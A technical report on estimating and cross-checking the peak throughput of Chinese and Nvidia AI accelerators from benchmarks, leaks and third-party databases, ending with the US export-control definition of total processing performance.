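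The clock rate can be measured by timing a chain of instructions in which each needs the result of the one before, so the chip cannot overlap them. The chain takes time T = N/f, where N is the number of cycles and f is the clock rate. *Benchmarking Ultra-Low-Power μNPUs* (2025) uses this relation to compare small processors with different clock rates fairly. A chain of 1 billion cycles that takes 0.606 seconds implies a clock rate of 1.65 GHz.

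N is hard to know because makers rarely disclose how many cycles an instruction takes. Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture*, list instruction latency among the details Nvidia has not documented for its B200. A four-cycle instruction at 1.65 GHz takes about as long as a five-cycle one at 2.06 GHz, so timing alone cannot distinguish the two clock rates. The usual remedy is to read the chip's cycle counter at both ends of the chain, which works only if the counter ticks with the core clock rather than at a fixed rate.

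To measure throughput, the tester needs independent multiplications, so that one can start before the previous one finishes. Ideally the inputs come from buffers next to the cores. If they come from main memory, the matrices have to be large. By the formula in *Ascend to Science*, multiplying two square FP16 matrices with n rows takes n/4 operations per byte moved. The cube cores of a 24-core 910C die can perform about 354 trillion operations per second, while its memory supplies 1.6 trillion bytes per second. Keeping the cores busy therefore takes about 221 operations per byte, which requires matrices with at least 885 rows.

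Dividing measured throughput by the core count and the clock rate gives the operations each core performs per cycle. *Ascend to Science* reports about 324 TFLOPS for FP16 matrix multiplication on one 910C die. With 25 cores at 1.85 GHz, that is 7,005 operations per core per cycle. A core's peak must be at least that high, and the next power of two is 8,192, the figure Huawei's designers gave for the first Ascend 910. A core that performed only 4,096 would need a clock above 3.1 GHz to match the measured throughput. This is evidence that the newer cube cores are as wide as the formula assumes.

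Running the same multiplication in each number format and comparing the speeds can show which formats a chip supports natively. A native format usually runs at a simple multiple of another format's speed. An emulated format is slower than the one it is built from, as FP32 is on the 910A. The best INT8 result on a 910C die, worked out below, is 1.9 times the best FP16 result, so the chip must have a native INT8 mode.

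A slow result is weaker evidence than a fast one. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (2026) reports that eight B200s ran a 70-billion-parameter language model 38 percent faster in BF16 than in FP16, although the hardware multiplies both formats at the same rate. There was no gap on a single B200. The paper concludes that the FP16 software used a less efficient method for communication or attention when it split the model across several chips. If the chip had been undocumented, a tester might have concluded that its hardware was slower in FP16.

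### Results on chips with known peaks

Nvidia's chips show how accurate the method is, because Nvidia publishes their peaks. *Benchmarking and Dissecting the Nvidia Hopper GPU Architecture* (2024) tested the A100, the H800 (an H100 variant made for China) and the RTX 4090, a graphics card. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025) lists the power each chip drew and its throughput per watt. Multiplying the two gives each chip's throughput for an older matrix instruction that runs on all three.

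| Chip | Nvidia's dense FP16 peak (TFLOPS) | Measured with the older instruction | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 310 | 99% |
| H800 | 756.5 | 494 | 65% |
| RTX 4090 | 330.3 | 357 | 108% |

On the A100 the method works almost perfectly. In INT8 the same calculation gives 608 TOPS, or 97 percent of the peak.

The H800 result is also a correct lower bound, but as an estimate of the peak it is a third too low. The chip has a newer instruction for larger blocks, and the 2024 study reports that this instruction reaches speeds that "closely approach peak performance" once the blocks are at least 64 columns wide. A tester who knew only the older instruction would have seen no sign that the chip could run faster. The same could happen on an Ascend chip if Huawei's manuals left out its fastest instruction.

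The RTX 4090 performed above the peak on its datasheet, probably because the card ran about 8 percent faster than the clock rate Nvidia used to calculate that peak. A published peak is therefore not always a physical limit, and a measurement above it is not necessarily an error.

These studies tested single instructions. Ordinary programs that multiply whole matrices also have to move data and write back results, so they reach a lower share of peak. *How To Scale Your Model* reports around 80 to 85 percent on the H100. Most published Ascend measurements come from whole-matrix programs like these.

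### SemiAnalysis's tests of a 950PR

Shan and Patel (2026) published tests of a running Ascend 950PR in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, an October article for SemiAnalysis. Their main tool was the pointer chase, a program in which each memory read returns the address of the next. Each read has to wait for the one before, so dividing the total time by the number of reads gives the average delay per read.

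Shan and Patel first ran the chase in more and more parallel blocks. The delay stayed near 134 nanoseconds up to 18 blocks and rose to 182 at 56, probably because the cores were competing for memory. At 64 blocks it jumped to 391, slightly more than double the figure at 56. They interpret the jump as a second wave of work, which begins once all 56 vector cores are busy.

The delays at 56 and 64 blocks alone would fit any vector core count from 56 to 63. But Shan and Patel list the part with 28 cube cores, and the 950 has two vector cores for each, which makes 56, so the timing and the listed count support each other.

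The next test sorted the cores by die. Shan and Patel ran a chase on every cube and vector core in turn and recorded how long each took to read the same addresses, spread over 128 mebibytes. A core takes a different amount of time to read memory attached to the other die than memory attached to its own, so cores on the same die should have similar patterns of delays. The cores fell into two groups, which matched the two dies.

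A third test showed which cores share resources. One vector core ran a chase while another core either moved data or did arithmetic that needed no memory. If the data traffic slowed the chase more than the arithmetic did, the two cores were probably sharing a path to memory. By running cube and vector cores together, Shan and Patel also found that each unit contains one cube core and two vector cores, as Huawei's white paper states. They did this without opening the chip, though they note that the physical positions in their diagram are only schematic.

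The tested part's 28 cube cores match an official bin, but its 128 GiB of memory does not. Huawei's white paper pairs 28 cores with 112 GB and 32 cores with 128 GB, and Tom's Hardware also gives 112 GB as the maximum for the Atlas 350 card. The difference between binary and decimal gigabytes is too small to explain the mismatch. Shan and Patel write that many variants of the 950 have appeared, and that some are probably virtualised, simulated or meant only for testing. They also say that Huawei pairs weaker memory with weaker compute, so a part with the fewest cores and the larger memory is odd.

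The chip may have 32 cores, of which its software exposes only 28. Its delays would still jump at the same point, because the test counts only the cores a program can use. This matters for the peak because Huawei rates the 32-core version 14 percent higher. Alternatively, Huawei may have made a version that the white paper leaves out.

The pointer chases do not establish the clock rate, because the number of cycles a read takes is unknown. A delay of 134 nanoseconds is 221 cycles at 1.65 GHz, the rate that follows from the white paper, and 248 cycles at 1.85 GHz. A matrix test would be more informative. If the white paper's figures are right, the 28 cube cores should reach just under 378 TFLOPS in FP16 in a well-written test. A higher result would mean that the clock is faster or the cores are wider than Huawei's figures imply. Shan and Patel's article also covers compute performance, but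 only paying subscribers can read it.

### Matrix multiplication on the 910 family

More has been published about the older chips, mostly by Huawei or teams that include its staff.

| Chip | Test | Measured throughput | Share of the peak the source assumes | Share of the cube cores' peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910B, 20 cores | FP16 matrices, *Ascend to Science* | 259 TFLOPS | 88% of 294.9 | 88% of 294.9 |
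| 910B, 24 cores | One FP16 shape, Zhou and colleagues | 263 TFLOPS | 70% of 376 | 74% of 354 |
| 910C, one die | FP16 matrices, *Ascend to Science* | 324 TFLOPS | 85.5% of 378.9 | 85.5% of 378.9 |
| 910C, one die | Six sets of INT8 matrices, *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* | 582 to 621 TOPS | 77.4 to 82.7% of 752 | 82 to 88% of 708 |
| 910C, both dies | BF16 attention, Liao and colleagues | 614 TFLOPS | 86.8% of about 707 | 86.8% of about 707 |

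The two results from *Ascend to Science* are the best outside evidence, since they come from Pengcheng Laboratory rather than Huawei. The laboratory warmed up the chips, ran each test at least three times and reported the average. It used a pre-release build of version 8.0 of CANN, Huawei's programming software for Ascend, and warns that its results depend on how mature the software is.

Zhou and colleagues used version 9.0. They published times for multiplying a matrix with 12,288 rows and 16,991 columns by one with 688 columns. This multiplication takes 287 billion operations, and their fastest version finished in 1,091 microseconds, which gives the 263 TFLOPS in the table.

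For its INT8 tests, Huawei multiplied four or eight groups of matrices with sides of 2,048 to 8,192. The inputs were in INT8 and the outputs in BF16. Huawei published the utilization and the memory bandwidth but no throughput, so the figures in the table need some arithmetic. In the fastest test, each group takes 481 billion operations. Reading both input matrices once and writing the output once moves 151 million bytes, so the chip performs 3,186 operations per byte. Huawei reports a bandwidth of 195 gigabytes per second:

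3,186 operations per byte × 195 billion bytes per second = 621 trillion operations per second

Dividing 621 by the stated utilization of 82.7 percent gives a peak of 751 TOPS. The same calculation for the other five tests gives between 751 and 753. Huawei must have assumed 752 TOPS per die, the peak that includes the vector cores. The close fit also suggests that Huawei calculated the bandwidth from the matrix sizes instead of measuring it. If so, the real memory traffic could have been higher, though the die can read up to 1,600 gigabytes per second and probably had plenty of bandwidth to spare.

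### What a lower bound rules out

For a throughput measurement to be a lower bound on a chip's peak, the tester must count each multiply-accumulate as two operations and exclude multiplications the chip skipped. The timer must run until the chip finishes the work, not just until the program hands it over. The tester must also check the answers, because a program that leaves out part of the calculation will look fast. Pengcheng Laboratory reports checking its results against references before publishing any speeds.

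With those conditions met, the 614 TFLOPS attention result from Liao and colleagues rules out two lower peaks for the 910C. One is the peak of a single 910B, which CSET's interpretation of Huawei's documents implied. The other is 527 TFLOPS, half of the misprinted INT8 peak in the CloudMatrix384 paper. The attention result alone does not rule out the 640 TFLOPS implied by XPU.pub's estimates. If two dies can each sustain Pengcheng Laboratory's 324 TFLOPS at the same time, their combined 648 TFLOPS would rule out that figure too.

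The measurements are not precise enough to distinguish between the more plausible figures for the cube cores of one die, which are 354 TFLOPS with 24 cores and 379 with 25. The laboratory measured 324 TFLOPS, which is below both and so rules out neither. The 910C die was 1.25 times as fast as the 20-core 910B, which falls between the formula's predictions of 1.20 for a 24-core die and 1.28 for a 25-core one.

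CSET's correction of the 910B3's clock rate, from 1.65 to 1.8 GHz, is a similar case. The laboratory measured 259 TFLOPS on a 20-core 910B. At 1.65 GHz the chip's cube cores would peak at 270 TFLOPS, so the test would have reached 96 percent of the limit. That is possible, but unusually high for ordinary matrix software. At 1.8 GHz the test would have reached 88 percent, which is more typical. The measurement makes CSET's correction more likely but doesn't prove it.

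An analyst can estimate the peak by assuming a typical utilization. If the 910C's software were as efficient as Nvidia's, at 80 to 85 percent, a result of 324 TFLOPS would imply a peak of 381 to 405 TFLOPS per die. If it reached the 95 percent typical of Google's TPUs, the peak would be 341. These are estimates, not bounds, and their range is too wide to identify the bin.

### Utilization depends on the assumed peak

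The same measurements give different utilization figures depending on the peak they are divided by. Using the 910C's cube-core peak of 708 TFLOPS instead of 752 raises every utilization figure by about 6 percent. Huawei's INT8 results, for example, rise from 77.4–82.7 percent to 82–88 percent.

High utilization therefore can't confirm the peak used to calculate it. Pengcheng Laboratory's 324 TFLOPS is 85.5 percent of its assumed peak and would be 92 percent of the peak for a 24-core die, and both percentages are believable. Only a result above 100 percent would show that something was wrong, and the mistake might be in the assumed clock, as the RTX 4090 shows. If a paper reports the throughput, or the matrix sizes and times, readers can recalculate utilization with a different peak.

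*CANN Bench* (2026), which scores AI-written programs for Ascend chips, also depends on listed peak rates. It compares each program's running time with the shortest time the hardware would allow, which it calculates from the peak rate of each unit. If a listed peak were too high, programs that depend on that unit would look less efficient than they are.

### Why measurements fall short

Measured throughput often falls short of a chip's peak because the chip reaches its power or temperature limit and lowers its clock, which engineers call throttling. Liao and colleagues cite a program from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that reached 660 TFLOPS on the server version of the H800, which was 66.7 percent of the chip's full peak but 80 percent of its throttled peak. The throttled peak was therefore about 825 TFLOPS, 17 percent below the 989 on the datasheet. A tester who had neither the datasheet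 nor a clock reading from the run could have mistaken 825 TFLOPS for the chip's full peak.

Cooling and power supply also differ between servers. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* found that the closer Nvidia's B300 came to its 1,100-watt power limit, the faster it ran relative to the B200.

A chip near its power limit can hold a higher clock when multiplying zeros than when multiplying random numbers, because zeros use less power. The 2024 study of Nvidia's chips therefore timed the H800 with both. The type of instruction can also affect the clock. According to the 2025 study, the H800's sparse instructions lowered the clock so much that they did not run twice as fast as the dense ones. A fair test uses random data, runs long enough for the chip to heat up, and records the clock throughout.

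On Ascend chips, immature software seems to be at least as important. Huawei's own library took 3,246 microseconds (89 TFLOPS) for the multiplication that Zhou and colleagues ran in 1,091 microseconds (263 TFLOPS) on the same chip. Most of the gain came from rearranging data to suit the chip's buffers and from fetching the next block while the current one was still in use. Nvidia's hardware does more of this automatically. Xue and colleagues explain that on the 910A, the program has to explicitly request every transfer between memory and the cores, and no hardware cache makes up for a poor choice of block size. Across about 80,000 matrix shapes, Huawei's library averaged 71.5 TFLOPS on the 910B, so using that average as an estimate of the peak would understate it by a factor of five.

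Better software can also raise the bound within months. Huawei's June 2025 paper reports 65.4 percent utilization for attention on the 910C, or about 490 TFLOPS for the package. By September, Liao and colleagues had reached 614 TFLOPS, 25 percent more, although the two tests may have used different settings.

The same program can give a poor bound because the job is too small. Liao and colleagues' program ran at 288 TFLOPS with one new token per request and a context of 1,024 tokens, and at more than twice that speed with two new tokens per request and a context of 16,384 tokens.

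Memory explains much of the rest. *CANN Bench* calculated which part of an Ascend chip would limit each of 1,060 test cases if the software were perfect. Data movement was the limit in 63 percent of them, the vector cores in 26 percent and the cube cores in 11 percent. Most everyday operations therefore cannot be used to measure the matrix peak, however well someone programs them. In *Ascend to Science*, matrix-vector multiplication ran at 0.7 to 1.5 TFLOPS and barely improved from the 910B to the 910C.

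### Remote access and firmware

A tester who rents a chip has less control than one who owns it. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* describes a cloud service that offers either whole servers or containers, which are isolated software environments on a shared machine. The tester can't read the package's markings or inspect the cooling remotely. A power limit set by the operator, or another customer's program on the same chip, would look like slower hardware.

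Even when a tester has the chip, every test goes through Huawei's driver and firmware, which start up the device, allocate its memory and schedule its commands. They also supply the core count, clock rate and memory size that a status tool displays. A tester can check some of these figures without trusting the firmware. Filling the memory with random data and reading it back shows whether all 128 GiB exist. The tester can also time a run of several minutes with another computer's clock, in case the chip's own timer is wrong.

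These checks detect overstated specifications much more easily than understated ones. If the firmware reported 32 cores on a chip with 28, the delays would jump too early. If it reported 28 on a chip with 32 and left the other four unused, every test result would be consistent with the false number. The tests would also miss a cap on the clock rate, which a later firmware update could remove. A photograph of the die would show the four hidden cores, but not whether they work.

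## H20, PPU and C500: figures from leaks and third-party databases

Most people who quote a chip's peak throughput have never run the chip and take the number from a news story or an online database. The reliability of such figures varies, as three accelerators sold in China show. The leaked specifications of Nvidia's H20 agree with nearly everything published since. Alibaba's PPU gained a reputation as the H20's equal because of a television broadcast that, judging by press accounts, gave no peak throughput. Published FP16 peaks for MetaX's C500 range from 128 to 280 TFLOPS.

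### The H20 leak

*Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 9 November 2023) described the H20, L20 and L2, three chips that Nvidia was preparing for China after the US tightened its export rules. Only paying subscribers could read the full specifications, so most people learned them from other outlets. Patel said the information came from a "Taiwan source", according to Fierce Electronics' *Nvidia skirts latest US export rules*. Star Market Daily, a Chinese outlet, also described the chips and cited unnamed sources, who may have included the same person.

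Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Readies New AI and HPC GPUs for China Market* and Appuals' *NVIDIA Readies At Least 3 New Hopper AI GPUs* relayed the leaked values in the table below. The second column comes from a listing by a seller called Vipera, which appears in Tom's Hardware's *New Nvidia AI GPUs designed to get around US export bans*. The third comes from *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute*, an October 2026 study by Li, Liu and colleagues of how to meter computing time. They work at KunlunMeta, a Shanghai company that runs servers with several makers' chips, and call their unit of computing the D-PIN SCU.

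| Specification | Leak | Seller's listing | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 and BF16, dense (TFLOPS) | 148 | 148 | about 148 |
| FP8 and INT8 (trillions of operations per second) | 296 | 296 | |
| FP64 (TFLOPS) | 1 | 1 | |
| Memory | 96 GB | 96 GB HBM3 | 96 GB HBM3 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Every value agrees, but the columns may not be independent. Vipera described the cards as "coming soon" and could have copied the leak. Li and colleagues write that vendor and third-party sources agree on the H20, but they cite no document for the chip. They run two servers with eight H20s each and could have timed a matrix multiplication, but they have no benchmark records for the H20.

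Nvidia's rivals also seem to use 148 TFLOPS for the H20. Li and colleagues quote a claim that AMD's MI308X, another chip made for China, has 1.57 times the H20's computing power. Dividing the MI308X's official 233 TFLOPS by 1.57 gives 148. Huawei's comparison of its Atlas 350 card with the H20 also fits this figure. These companies could have taken it from the leak too, but they had good reason to check a figure they were using to sell their own products.

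The H20's memory bandwidth is slightly less certain. According to the same claim, the MI308X has 1.4 times as much. The MI308X's 5.3 TB/s is only 1.33 times the 4.0 TB/s that Li and colleagues list for the H20 in their table, and they match the claim by using 3.9 TB/s instead.

An analyst could not have worked out the H20's peak from its core count either. Li and colleagues say it has about 41 percent fewer processor blocks than the H100, which leaves 78 of 132. Scaling the H100's dense FP16 peak by that ratio gives 585 TFLOPS, about four times the leaked figure of 148. If the leaked figure is right, Nvidia also cut the matrix rate of each block to about a quarter of the H100's, which a photograph of the die would not show.

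Vipera lists 44 TFLOPS for the H20 in ordinary FP32, which doesn't fit the formula. At the H100's top clock of 1,980 MHz, 78 blocks would reach only 39.5 TFLOPS. Reaching 44 would require a clock of 2.2 GHz or about 87 blocks. Either the block count is wrong, the H20 runs faster than the H100, or the 44 is an error.

An accurate leaked figure can still mislead when it is compared with a figure calculated on a different basis. Tom's Hardware compared the H20's dense peak of 148 TFLOPS with the H100's sparse peak of 1,979. This makes the H20 look 7.5 percent as fast as the H100, but comparing dense peaks gives 15 percent.

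### The PPU broadcast

On 16 September 2025, China Central Television showed a China Unicom data centre in Qinghai province. The footage included a table titled "Comparison of Key Parameters Between Domestic and NV Cards", according to TrendForce's *Alibaba T-Head PPU Lands China Unicom Deal, Reportedly Matches NVIDIA H20 Performance* (2025). The domestic chips were Huawei's Ascend 910B, Biren's 104P and the PPU from T-Head, Alibaba's chip unit.

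Wallstreetcn's *Alibaba's brand new AI chip exposed* (2025) lists 96 GB of HBM2e for the PPU, 80 GB of HBM2e for Nvidia's A800 and 96 GB of the newer HBM3 for the H20. Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba’s AI chip goes head-to-head with Nvidia H20 in state-backed benchmark demo* adds a chip-to-chip link speed of 700 GB/s, a PCIe connection and 400 watts of board power.

None of these figures is a peak throughput, yet the articles describe a chip that matches the H20's performance. Memory figures can't support that conclusion, because a chip with less memory can have a higher peak. The A800 is an A100 with slower links, so its dense FP16 peak is 312 TFLOPS, more than twice the H20's, even though it has less memory.

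The broadcast turned out to be accurate. On 29 January 2026, T-Head put the Zhenwu 810E chip on its website, and Caixin Global's *Alibaba Unveils New AI Chip to Rival Nvidia's China Offerings* (2026) identified it as the PPU shown in the footage. Chen's *T-Head Unveils Specs of Its AI Chip* (2026) and TrendForce both report the same 96 GB of HBM2e and 700 GB/s as the broadcast. Neither gives a peak throughput.

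Reporters compared the chip with others instead of giving a peak. Caixin Global's *Alibaba's New Processor Shows Applications Are Key to AI Chip Success* (2026) places it between the A800 and the H20, apparently based on its memory and links. TechNode's *Alibaba's T-Head unveils self-developed AI chip Zhenwu 810E* (2026) cites industry insiders who say that it is comparable to the H20 and that some upgraded versions surpass the A100. If they meant FP16 peaks, the basic chip would reach about 148 TFLOPS and the upgraded ones more than 312. Such a wide gap between versions of one chip seems unlikely, so the insiders may have been comparing speed on particular programs.

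Alibaba Cloud's *SDK release notes* describe running the DeepSeek-R1 model on the 810E in both BF16 and INT8. They recommend INT8 because the BF16 version leaves too little memory for the data the model keeps about earlier tokens. The notes therefore show that the software accepts both formats, but not that the chip is faster in either.

The 810E's FP16 peak can be roughly estimated from T-Head's next chip, the M890. According to KrASIA's *T-Head unveils Zhenwu M890 chip*, the company said in May 2026 that the M890 delivers three times the performance of the 810E. Peddie's *Alibaba’s T-Head builds China’s Nvidia alternative* lists the M890 at 0.6 PFLOPS in FP16, which would put the 810E at 200 TFLOPS. This estimate holds only if "performance" meant the FP16 peak. The M890 also supports FP4, and T-Head may have compared different formats or timed a real model. The 810E's peak is best recorded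 as unpublished, with 200 TFLOPS as a guess.

The headline of Wccftech's *Alibaba Targets NVIDIA Hopper With Zhenwu M890 AI Chip* puts the M890 at three times the H20, but T-Head's own table, which the article reproduces, uses the 810E as the baseline for the threefold claim. Someone may have combined "three times the 810E" with "the 810E is comparable to the H20". If Peddie's 0.6 PFLOPS is right, the M890's FP16 peak is four times the H20's.

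A similar error affects a shipment figure, with larger consequences. Wccftech reports that T-Head had shipped about 560,000 Zhenwu chips in total. Peddie attributes all 560,000 to the M890, which T-Head had only just unveiled. At 600 TFLOPS each, the total would be 336 EFLOPS. If nearly all were 810Es at about 200 TFLOPS, it would be about 112 EFLOPS.

### The C500 and the K100

Li and colleagues needed specifications because they rate each chip against the H100 with a weighted score. Peak throughput counts for 35 percent, memory bandwidth for 25, memory capacity for 20, link speed for 15 and energy efficiency for 5. They calculated the scores once from published specifications and once from their own benchmarks, and the results differ widely. The C500, made by the Chinese company MetaX, scores 0.47 from specifications and 0.68 from benchmarks, while AMD's MI300X scores 1.55 and 0.89. Li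 and colleagues published only the combined scores, so outsiders can't use the benchmarks to check any chip's peak.

For the C500, they found two FP16 peaks, 240 and 280 TFLOPS, and concluded that each belongs to a different physical form of the chip. The 240 figure is for a PCIe card, which plugs into a slot in an ordinary server and draws up to 350 watts. The 280 figure is for an OAM module, which mounts flat on a special server board and draws 450 watts. A chip with less power usually has to run at a lower clock speed, so it is plausible that the card's peak is 14 percent lower.

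The origin of both numbers is less clear. Li and colleagues call 280 the "official" value, but in their reference list it appears only in their notes on a page of flopper.io, a hardware database. Their notes on MetaX's own pages cover memory, links, power and server layouts, but not throughput. The 240 comes from a public compilation that they don't name. Physical form may well explain the difference, but an analyst should ask MetaX for a datasheet before relying on either figure.

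EvoKernel's *沐曦 曦云 C500* gives a third value, 128 TFLOPS for the PCIe card, and labels it a vendor claim. The entry also puts eight cards in one high-speed group, but Li and colleagues found on MetaX's pages that the card links only in twos or fours and that groups of eight need the OAM module. The entry therefore probably mixes the PCIe and OAM versions, and a note at the bottom of the page reads "some fields are best-available estimates".

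The chip's memory bandwidth has an error that physics can catch. Li and colleagues found 1.2 TB/s in some sources, 1.8 in others and 18 in a few comparison tables. The C500's memory has 4,096 data lines. At 3.6 gigabits per second on each line, the most it can carry is:

4,096 lines × 3.6 gigabits per second ÷ 8 bits per byte = 1,843 GB/s, or 1.84 TB/s

A bandwidth of 18 TB/s would need lines ten times as fast, so it is almost certainly a misplaced decimal point.

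The same test doesn't show which of the other two values is correct. A bandwidth of 1.2 TB/s needs only 2.3 gigabits per second per line, an ordinary speed for older HBM2. Whether 1.8 TB/s is possible depends on the maximum speed the analyst assumes for HBM2e. CSET used a limit equivalent to 3.2 gigabits per second per line, which would rule out 1.8 TB/s as well. If Li and colleagues are right that HBM2e can run at 3.6, the 1,800 GB/s that Huawei employees list for the 910B is at least physically possible.

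A suffix marks a much larger difference between chips from Hygon, another Chinese designer. Li and colleagues found 24.5 TFLOPS in FP16 and 32 GB of memory for the K100, but 192 TFLOPS, 7.8 times as much, and 64 GB for the K100-AI. The memory sizes suggest two distinct products, but part of the gap in TFLOPS could come from counting different compute units. The study does not specify which units each figure covers. If 24.5 is the rate of the vector units and 192 that of the matrix units, the actual difference in peak performance between the chips is smaller.

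EvoKernel's *海光 DCU K100* entry combines the K100's name with the K100-AI's 192 TFLOPS. It also lists 96 GB of HBM3, 600 watts and 96 compute units, none of which match either chip.

In July 2024 a user ran a test on a card listed as a "DCU K100_AI", and Geekbench (2024) recorded 64 GB of memory, 120 compute units and a maximum clock of 1,400 MHz. The memory size matches the figure Li and colleagues give for the K100-AI, but the other readings don't quite support the published peak of 192 TFLOPS. To reach that peak, each unit would have to perform 1,143 operations per cycle, and hardware designers normally use powers of two. With 1,024 operations per cycle, the card would peak at 172 TFLOPS, or at 192 if its clock were 1.56 GHz. The published peak may belong to a faster version, or the software may have reported a lower clock than the card can reach.

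### How the 910B's sources disappeared

Li and colleagues list the Ascend 910B's FP16 peak as 376 TFLOPS, plus or minus 6 percent, and call this a "third-party academic teardown estimate". They attribute the teardown to CSET, by way of flopper.io, but CSET took its figures from Huawei's own documents and did not take any chips apart. The label matters because a reader who also found the 376 figure in a Huawei paper would think that two independent methods had produced the same result.

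Li and colleagues also write that Huawei has never published chip-level specifications for the 910B, although the documents CSET used list them by model.

The 6 percent margin also narrowly excludes the figure it was meant to cover. The supposed teardown gave about 400 TFLOPS, 24 more than the 376 that Li and colleagues had been using. They divided 24 by 400 to get 6 percent, then applied that margin to 376, which gives an interval of 353 to 399. Dividing by 376 would have given 6.4 percent and an interval that reached 400.

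A margin of error is unsuitable here because 376 and 400 are the correct peaks for two different models, the 910B2 and the 910B1. The interval also leaves out the two slower models, and the 910B4's peak is 21 percent below the bottom of the range. Li and colleagues run four servers of 910Bs and know that Huawei's software identifies the models as ascend910b1 to ascend910b4. They could have found the right peak by reading that identifier on their own machines. The mistake barely affects their main result, since moving the peak from 353 to 399 changes the chip's score only from 0.50 to 0.52.

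Other websites list the peak figures of older chips for the 910B. EvoKernel's *昇腾 910B* lists 320 TFLOPS and 32 cores, and ewbang's *HuaWei Ascend 910B* lists 256 TFLOPS.

| FP16 peak given for the "910B" (TFLOPS) | Where | The chip it belongs to |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | ewbang | First Ascend 910, as launched in 2019 |
| 320 | EvoKernel | Fastest version of the first Ascend 910 |
| 376 | Li and colleagues | 910B2 |
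| 400 | flopper.io, as cited by Li and colleagues | 910B1 |

All four are genuine Huawei figures. Averaging them would give 338, which is the peak of no chip at all.

EvoKernel's error seems to have spread to its page on the 910C, which gives the chip 64 AI cores. That is double the 32 cores that EvoKernel wrongly gives the 910B, whereas *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* lists 48 for the 910C. The page puts the figure under the heading "vendor floorplan", with a green mark, but the footnote for the core count is tagged "社区估算" ("community estimate") and says the details are partly derived from what Huawei disclosed about the 910B. That footnote and the one for the vendor's claims both link to the same general Huawei product page, so the links don't help readers tell the estimate from the vendor's claims.

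The page's vendor label on the 910C's 800 TFLOPS is more defensible. Huawei's papers support lower values, but Tom's Hardware gives 800 in its coverage of the roadmap Huawei presented in September 2025, so the company may have used the round number itself.

### Rules for using second-hand figures

An analyst should trace a number back to someone who measured it, calculated it or made the chip. The H20's figures can be traced only as far as Patel's unnamed contact in Taiwan, and the C500's 240 TFLOPS only as far as an unnamed compilation. CompareAll's *NVIDIA GeForce H20 (96GB)* shows 13 fields and "0 source links", so its figures can't be traced at all. It lists the H20's power as 700 watts, which is the H100's figure, while Li and colleagues give about 400 watts.

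Copies of a figure count as one source, and shared mistakes help identify them. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Preps More Hopper AI GPUs For Chinese Market* and Appuals both describe all three leaked Nvidia chips as Hopper, although the L20 and L2 are Ada Lovelace chips. Both also quote 296 TFLOPS without the number format. They credit the same SemiAnalysis article, so they add no evidence for the figure. Unusual details can also reveal copying. 21CTO's *Alibaba’s PPU Chip Outperforms NVIDIA A800* gives the PPU a "PCIe 5.0×15" connection, but PCIe slots for such cards have 16 lanes, so any page that repeats the 15 has probably copied it from 21CTO.

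When a leaked peak has no precision label, arithmetic can often supply one. Appuals reports a "performance density" of 2.9 for the H20, which is the peak times the bit length, divided by the die area in square millimetres. If the peak of 296 is an 8-bit figure, the die must measure about 817 square millimetres, close to the H100's 814. If it were a 16-bit figure, the die would be twice that size, which is larger than chipmakers can print in one piece. The calculation shows that the leaker meant 296 as an 8-bit figure, but it can't confirm that the chip reaches that peak.

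Dividing one published figure by another also exposes obvious errors. For the 910B, ewbang lists 256 TFLOPS, 350 watts and 5.2 TFLOPS per watt, but 256 divided by 350 is 0.73.

A measured result far above the theoretical limit is another warning that a listed figure may be wrong. In EvoKernel, one test of each chip puts the C500 at 134 percent and the 910B at 150 percent of the limit set by the chip's listed peak and memory bandwidth. A chip can beat its datasheet by a few percent if its clock runs high, but not by half. Correcting the peak may not be enough to explain the 910B's result. If arithmetic was the bottleneck in that test, the chip ran at 480 TFLOPS, which is more than even the 910B1 can do, so the test result or another input must also be wrong. EvoKernel's calculator nevertheless uses 150 percent, instead of its default of 50 percent, to predict how fast the 910B will run other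 models.

Each figure needs a record of the exact model, physical form and number format, whether the peak is dense or sparse, and which units it counts. Li and colleagues found major databases listing 81.72 TFLOPS in FP16 for AMD's MI308X, whose official peak is 233 TFLOPS. The lower figure is the vector units' rate, and the databases had copied the remaining fields from the MI300X. A note reading "FP16, vector units only" would have kept the 81.72 figure usable. If a source omits one of these details, the record should mark it as unknown, because later readers can't tell a guess from a specification.

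## US export rules: a legal definition of peak and a laboratory check

US export law settles most of the choices that make published peaks differ. Whether a chip needs a licence for China depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP), defined in entry 3A090 of the Commerce Department's control list. Since January 2026, exporters of some chips have also needed an independent laboratory to check the TPP before shipping.

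### The definition in 3A090

The formula first appeared in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule from the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports. The version that later rules refer to is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

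TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all processing units

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions. Each counts as two operations, so the first two terms together normally equal the TOPS or TFLOPS on a datasheet. The bit length is that of the longest number going into the multiplication. Nvidia's H200, which has the same dense FP16 peak as the H100, works out as follows:

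989.5 TFLOPS × 16 bits = 15,832

In FP8 the chip is twice as fast, but each number is half as long, so its TPP is again 15,832. If two formats give different values, the higher one counts, so a maker can't lower a chip's TPP by advertising a smaller format. The Ascend 950's top bin reaches 2,007 TFLOPS in MXFP4, which gives a TPP of 8,028 (2,007 × 4), but its legal value is the 8,752 it gets in FP16 (547 × 16).

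Only the dense peak counts. With Nvidia's sparse figure, the H200 would have a TPP of 31,664.

The TPP sum covers every processing unit on the "integrated circuit". Elsewhere in the 2025 rule, the bureau counts transistors for the "final packaged IC", so a package with two compute dies presumably counts as one circuit. On that reading, the two-die Ascend 910C has a TPP of 752 × 16 = 12,032, not the 6,016 of a single die.

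The peak must be the highest theoretically possible value, which the bureau assumes is the highest value the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure (both rules print "annual", evidently a slip for "manual"). Licence applicants calculate the TPP themselves, and the application rules republished by CustomsMobile encourage them to explain the calculation in a letter.

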